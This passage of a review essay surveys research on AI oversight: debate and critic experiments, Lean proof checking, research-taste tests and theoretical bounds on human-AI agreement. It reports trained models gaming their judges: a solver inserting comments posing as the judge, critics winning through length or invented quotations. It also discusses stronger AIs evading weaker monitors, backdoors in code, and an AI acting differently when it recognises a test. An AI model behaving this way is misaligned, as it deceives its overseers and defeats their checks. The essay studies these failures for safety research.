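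The calculator probably mattered little, because the researchers had an AI write the wrong answers and told it to prefer conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting in the wrong order, over arithmetic ones. The benchmark therefore tests whether debate exposes a misreading of a simple problem more than whether it can convey a computation the judge couldn't do.

Elasky and colleagues come closer to testing whether rival AIs can supply reasoning the judge lacks. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model acted as a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole answer. Their version of consultancy had no critic, and the consultant defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

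They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the work for itself:

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
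| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge came within 3 points of the critic after reading its criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

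Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it can't show whether either condition alone would be enough.

A critic would meet the first condition by naming the bad input in the overseer's program, and the overseer would meet the second by testing that input. Critics helped in much the same way in the programming tasks, by supplying inputs on which the solution failed.

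It is less clear that rivalry produced these gains. The critic was free to agree with the solver, and nobody trained either of them to win. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on the same research, the researchers agreed with a reader that their form of debate is not adversarial. The experiment supports asking a capable checker for a second opinion, which is a more modest idea than the original proposal.

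### Training the rivals to win

The case for debate depends on what AIs learn to do when rewarded for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, saw the full solution. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the solver soon did better.

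Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own. By 60% of the way through training, it did so almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the 72.6% peak without a critic.

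The 2-point gain is small, but the stability may be more valuable, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

However, the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, and they think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. But some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply in a further round made the judge's verdicts more reliable.

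In another experiment, the researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The same model could learn to recognise which solutions were right, but it learned to persuade the judge only slowly. An AI may therefore have the reasoning the judge lacks and still fail to convey it.

Other attempts to optimise debaters have had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues also raised the solver's accuracy on mathematics, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitates training by generating many arguments and keeping those that do best. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic improved accuracy in that study, but optimising the critic against the solver brought little further improvement.

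In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The questions were about long passages, which the estimator could read in full. Both players started as copies of a one-billion-parameter model, and stronger models judged the final sub-claims. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

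Guan and Hou describe this result as the players settling into uninformative strategies, and they blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn. But the prover's behaviour barely differed from the untrained model's, which suggests a simpler explanation, that it learned no strategy at all. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear improvement, but these are still small models, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. The researchers did not test obfuscated arguments, so the result provides little evidence about whether the protocol can defeat them. It does show that developers need more than a theorem about ideal players to train real ones.

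### A market with one model on both sides

*From Competition to Coordination* tested market making on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Two copies of the same language model played the predictor and the adversary. They continued until the last three predictions were within 0.2 of one another, or until the predictor had given ten.

The researchers compared each model's final answers with its first answers. Across the five sets of questions, the average change ranged from 6 to 10 points for Qwen models, from −1 to 3 for GPT models, and from −1 to 5 for Llama models. Individual results varied far more. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on questions about justice, while gpt-oss-120B lost 3 on everyday moral dilemmas.

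These gains don't show that a market can inform a weaker judge, because both sides were the same model and no human took part. Some of the improvement may also have come from extra computation, since the model had up to ten attempts at each question. A fairer test would let a lone model revise its answer as many times. The researchers did not train the adversary or test deceptive arguments, so Hubinger's main claim, that an adversary rewarded for moving the price will expose lies, remains untested.

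### When a proof checker does the judging

An overseer who can't follow an AI's reasoning is in the best position when the AI gives a formal proof. In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems, and Lean verified some of the proofs. Lean is a programming language with a small program, called the kernel, that checks that each step of a proof follows fixed rules. A person can therefore accept a theorem whose proof she could never have found and may not understand.

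Having a kernel check every step of a proof removes most of the difficulties that debate has with long arguments. The kernel catches any flaw in the proof, however persuasive the writing is. A single untrusted AI can supply the proof, so no rival AI is needed.

Suppose the overseer approves a program only if it comes with a Lean proof that its output is safe on every input. If even one input produces unsafe output, no valid proof exists, however cleverly the AI hid that input. The overseer may have to reject some safe programs because nobody can find a proof for them, but an AI that knows the rule in advance can write programs that are easier to prove safe.

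She still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what she means. Suppose she wants a payment program that never lets a customer overdraw an account, and the AI proves that "balance − withdrawal is at least zero" for every withdrawal the program allows. If the amounts are natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The statement is then true of every withdrawal, including one of 5 from a balance of 3. Lean would accept the proof, and customers could still overdraw. She needed a proof that "the withdrawal is no larger than the balance".

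She must also check which axioms the proof assumes and whether the program described in Lean is the one that will run. These checks can be far shorter than the proof, but they require an understanding of her purpose, which the kernel lacks. A rival AI might help by pointing out the withdrawal of 5 from a balance of 3, and she would see at once that the statement was wrong. None of the experiments above tried this use of debate.

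### Judgements that nobody can check

Much of what overseers have to decide has no formal statement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. An AI wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, all with a clear difference in score and strong confidence from the researchers.

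The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models means little. But the scores show no sign of the progress that AI made on theorems in the same year.

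The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Readers of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* added that people had only about ten minutes for each proposal, that Fable 5 did little reasoning before answering, and that nobody had tried a debate between models.

The human part of the study gives some support for debate. Baig and colleagues found that discussion, together with keeping only confident judgements, raised agreement from 53% to 68%. They measured agreement between researchers who had not talked to each other, so people were not simply giving in to their discussion partners. Some researchers had misread a proposal, which a colleague could correct by pointing to the text, but quoting the text couldn't settle disagreements about how well a technique would work.

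Competition has helped most clearly where a rival could point to something the judge could check, such as a passage in a story or an input that makes a program fail. The evidence is much weaker for judgements that rest on a long chain of reasoning. None of these trials used both human judges who had all the evidence and AIs trained to win, and none planted a flaw that was too hard for the critic to find. Their results are also averages, but a single approved program with a hidden flaw could be enough to cause a disaster. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future tests measure a procedure's worst-case performance.

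## Do guarantees for ideal reasoners carry over to limited ones?

A theorem can establish how a safety procedure performs in its worst case, which experiments can't do because nobody can test every case. But many of the theorems behind alignment proposals assume that a person or machine has unlimited computing power, and researchers disagree about how much such theorems reveal about real people and machines.

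### Chess on an unlimited computer

*Unbounded analysis*, an essay on method in alignment research, uses the history of computer chess to defend the study of ideal reasoners. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible sequence of moves. No computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later. But even with a fast machine, Poe wouldn't have known what a chess program had to do. Shannon worked that out, although his program was impractical.

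In *MIRI's Approach*, the research institute MIRI asks how one would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The program would have to identify carbon atoms in its model of the world, and keep track of them even after it discovered that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, and a bigger computer wouldn't have helped. MIRI argues that people who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power aren't ready to solve it with a real machine. An ideal also gives designers something to approximate, and probability theory has been useful to AI designers for this reason, although none of them tries to build a perfect Bayesian.

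*Unbounded analysis* adds that precise ideals are easier to criticise. Marcus Hutter specified AIXI exactly, so when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its reward signal, nobody could reply that he had meant something else. The essay also suggests that AIs may come closer to the ideals as they improve. Early chess programs made odd moves that reflected their particular algorithms, while modern ones mostly make good moves.

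In the LessWrong post *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, johnswentworth (2020) explains the logic behind this approach. Any solution that works with limited computing power also works with unlimited computing power, so removing the limit can't make a problem harder. If nobody can solve the problem even then, the difficulty must have a cause other than a shortage of computing power.

This argument is sound for problems but not for individual designs. The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5 after a long search and the $10 after a short one, so a design can fail with unlimited computation and work with less. A commenter similarly argued that some failures may appear only in the limit. johnswentworth replied that a fault in one algorithm with unlimited computation doesn't make the underlying problem hard, because designers can use another algorithm.

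Extra computing power makes oversight easier if the overseer has it, but harder if a hostile AI does. Rejecting every design that fails against an opponent with unlimited computing power would also mean rejecting encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring, which engineers have used for decades.

### What the ideal leaves out

A problem that can't be solved with unlimited computation can't be solved with less, but a solution that needs unlimited computation may not help a limited reasoner. For example, an overseer with unlimited computation would check the program with one bad input by running it on every input. The task is difficult only because a limited overseer can't do that.

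*Unbounded analysis* warns about this mistake. In its example, an agent has to decide whether to build a successor. The decision is easy if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but the agent must then be larger than the successor. That excludes the case the designers wanted to understand, in which an agent has to trust a successor at least as capable as itself. The essay recommends working out exactly what the simplification removed and requiring the next solution to include it. For oversight, that would mean treating the overseer's limits as part of the problem from the start.

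Those limits may matter more over time, because AIs may come closer to ideal reasoning as they improve, while people will not. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a contest between a weaker AI, the guard, and a stronger one that tries to evade it. They rated the AIs on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% of the time when the guard had to find a backdoor in code. These figures allow for intermediate AIs that each oversee a stronger one, and they fall further for stronger systems.

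People can also use better tools, so the outcome isn't settled. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and argues that automating the research could widen or narrow this gap.

### How much two reasoners must say to agree

Nayebi, who also designed the corrigible agent with five scores, has made the most detailed attempt to measure how much a reasoner's limits matter. It builds on a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two rational Bayesians start with the same probabilities (a common prior) and then learn different things. If each knows the other's current probability for a statement, knows that the other knows this, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has.

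They could reach this point by taking turns to announce their estimates, each revising in the light of the other's last one. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, worked out how long this takes. For their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of messages they need is at most about:

1 / (δε²)

Agreeing within 0.1 with probability 95% takes 1/(0.05 × 0.1²) = 2,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. This number doesn't depend on how much either party knows. Aaronson had expected the length of the conversation to explain why honest people disagree, but he concluded that it is not a major barrier to agreement.

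A person and an AI are unlikely to start with the same probabilities, however. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption and allows for several parties and goals. The model has these parts:

- N agents, some human and some AI
- M tasks, which can also be objectives such as honesty or privacy
- D, the number of possible states of the world that matter for a task
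- a score between 0 and 1 for every state in each task

The agents exchange messages until, for every task, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power can do this with a number of messages of the order of:

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

With one human, one AI and one task, this simplifies to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The D term comes from reaching a common prior. As long as the two disagree, their messages will keep surprising one of them, who can then rule out some states. After about D such steps, a common prior must exist and Aaronson's result applies.

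The growth is therefore linear in D, but D is often exponential in the length of a task's description. If the states are the possible 40-bit inputs to the program with one bad input, D is about 1.1 trillion. With 80-bit inputs, D is about 10^24.

These figures are upper limits, and a better method might need a shorter conversation. Nayebi also proves that, whatever method the agents use, in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. For one human, one AI, ten objectives and ε = 0.01, that is 10 × 4 × 6.6, or about 270 bits, roughly the length of a short sentence. This lower limit becomes a serious obstacle only when M is enormous, for example if every state needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI instead of trying to encode all human values. A stronger lower limit, which grows with D, applies only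 to methods that establish a common prior in a particular way and change the agents' beliefs gradually.

The factor of N² in the general limit looks doubtful to me. In Nayebi's (2025) proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, every agent has a private number and all must agree on a scaled total. Each pair needs about log(1/ε) bits, and Nayebi adds these up over all the pairs, but one message can serve many pairs. If every agent sent a rounded number to one coordinator, who then sent back the total, the number of bits sent would grow only slightly faster than N. The difference is small for one human and one AI.

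### The price of limited computation

Nayebi's bounded agents can work out the score of a given state and draw random states from their own starting beliefs or another agent's. Their messages also contain random noise, as a simple model of obscured intentions.

Before the conversation, each agent builds a tree of random samples with one level per message. It draws B samples, then B more for each of those, and so on. With B = 100, a ten-message conversation needs about 100^10 = 10^20 samples. Since the number of messages can grow with D, computing time can grow exponentially with D.

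In Nayebi's example, two agents share a prior and only need to agree to within 0.5, with probability one half. The formula gives a number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long and far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe.

This number is weak evidence that people and AIs can't agree in practice. It is an upper limit for one procedure, and agreeing within 0.5 can take no effort, because an agent that always answers 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible score. The number is huge because of a further requirement that an observer should find it hard to tell the conversation from one between ideal Bayesians. Aaronson added that requirement because agents who ignore all their evidence can agree trivially. But he presented it as a sufficient standard of honest effort, not a necessary one, and he expected others to improve the procedure considerably.

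Nayebi's result about rare events is more relevant to oversight. Suppose two agents' starting beliefs differ only by a small amount ν, because of a rare state. Nayebi proves that agents using these sample trees may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they start talking, or about a trillion samples if ν is one in a trillion. The overseer who runs random tests on her program has much the same problem.

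Nayebi concludes from this that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large task spaces, and advises developers to concentrate on the states that matter most for safety. Nayebi uses the lower bound that grows with D to extend the conclusion to agents with unlimited computing power. The advice is sensible, but the conclusion is broader than the proofs. The result about rare events covers only agents that learn by sampling, and the lower bound covers only agents that change their beliefs gradually and establish a common prior in one particular way. An overseer with a machine-checked proof that her program is safe on every input doesn't have to learn by sampling, or to change her beliefs and establish a common prior in that way.

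Limited reasoners can also agree quickly if they meet a weaker standard than Bayesian rationality. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and an AI model that take turns predicting a patient's outcome. Each one's predictions must be calibrated given the other's latest prediction. For example, on the days when the doctor predicts 30% after the model predicts 50%, the outcome must occur 30% of the time.

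Collina and colleagues prove that over enough days, two such parties will agree within ε on all but a fraction δ of the days, after at most 1/(δε²) rounds. With the earlier figures, that is the same 2,000 rounds that Aaronson's ideal reasoners need. If the parties only have to agree on what to do, 1/(δε) = 200 rounds are enough. Their final predictions are also more accurate than their initial ones. The method for calibrating an AI model is efficient, though the doctor has to be calibrated too. But with δ = 0.05, they may still disagree on up to one day in twenty, and the overseer can't choose which days those are.

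### Is agreement the right thing to measure?

Nayebi considers the objection that agreement is a poor model of alignment because people are not Bayesians and tend to hold on to their beliefs. Nayebi replies that the human has a reason to cooperate, since the AI has to align with something she already prefers, and that if alignment is inefficient even with ideal and willing participants, it will be no easier with real ones. Another objection is that people disagree constantly without destroying civilisation. Nayebi answers that making a sandwich requires less agreement than running a nuclear power plant, and that people should hold technology they choose to create to a higher standard than they hold one another.

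This is a good answer to the objection that the model overestimates people, but it doesn't show that agreement is enough for safety. Aaronson leaves aside whether the agents' shared estimate matches reality, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists when it does as an open question. An overseer and an AI could quickly agree that a flawed program has no flaws. In the market example with two switches, the traders agreed on 50% from the start even though their combined information determined the answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) therefore looks for conditions under which agreement also combines what the two sides know.

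An AI can also be safe without agreeing with humans. Nayebi's own corrigible agent waits for approval even when it expects the human to be wrong. A proof that agreement takes many resources therefore doesn't show that safe behaviour takes as many.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Whether a theorem helps an overseer depends on whose reasoning it covers and which cases it allows to go wrong. The table applies four kinds of guarantee to an overseer who has a single program to approve:

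| The guarantee holds | Examples | What she can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| For unbounded players | Optimal play in the original debate game; Aumann's theorem | Nothing, unless the real players can find the ideal moves |
| Only in the limit | Logical inductors; bounded rational inductive agents | Nothing by any particular date |
| On average over questions | Prover-estimator debate; the protocols of Collina and colleagues | A good result if her program is typical |
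| In the worst case, for bounded players | Doubly-efficient debate; machine-checked proofs | A good result for this program, if someone can produce the argument and she judges the simple parts correctly |

Only a worst-case guarantee for bounded players protects someone when an adversary has chosen the program she is asking about. But this kind of guarantee tends to cover the fewest questions. For instance, doubly-efficient debate requires an argument that an AI can write out in full, and there may be no such argument for a program with 80-bit inputs.

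In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that developers should not expect worst-case safety from highly capable AI. A useful agent has to improvise in a world that nobody can fully anticipate, so nobody can predict all of its behaviour. Minai thinks people can at best achieve behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone, which is what they expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. That standard works for humans partly because each person makes a limited number of decisions and different people make different mistakes. But an AI system may make millions of decisions, and all its copies may share the same faults.

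### A hundred errors in a million decisions

Suppose an AI makes a million decisions with an average error rate of 1 in 10,000, so it makes about 100 errors. Suppose also that ten of the decisions are critical, and an error in any of them would cause a disaster. If the errors fall at random, the chance of a disaster is about 10/10,000, or 0.1%. If an adversary can choose where the errors fall, all ten critical decisions can go wrong, even though the average error rate is the same.

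The adversary could be an outsider who has found inputs the AI handles badly, or the AI itself, if it can recognise critical decisions and predict which flaws the overseer will miss.

Reducing the error rate helps, but confirming the reduction takes a lot of testing. For a 99% chance of no errors in a million independent decisions, the error rate must be about 1 in 100 million. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, the overseer would need about 300 million tests without a failure. Even then, she would know the rate only for cases like those she tested, and an AI that could recognise a test might behave differently when it wasn't being tested.

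She could instead seek worst-case guarantees for the ten critical decisions and accept an average-case guarantee for the rest. This fits Nayebi's advice to concentrate on the states that matter most, and ten proofs may be feasible even if a million are not. But she would have to know which ten decisions are critical, and that may depend on consequences she hasn't worked out.
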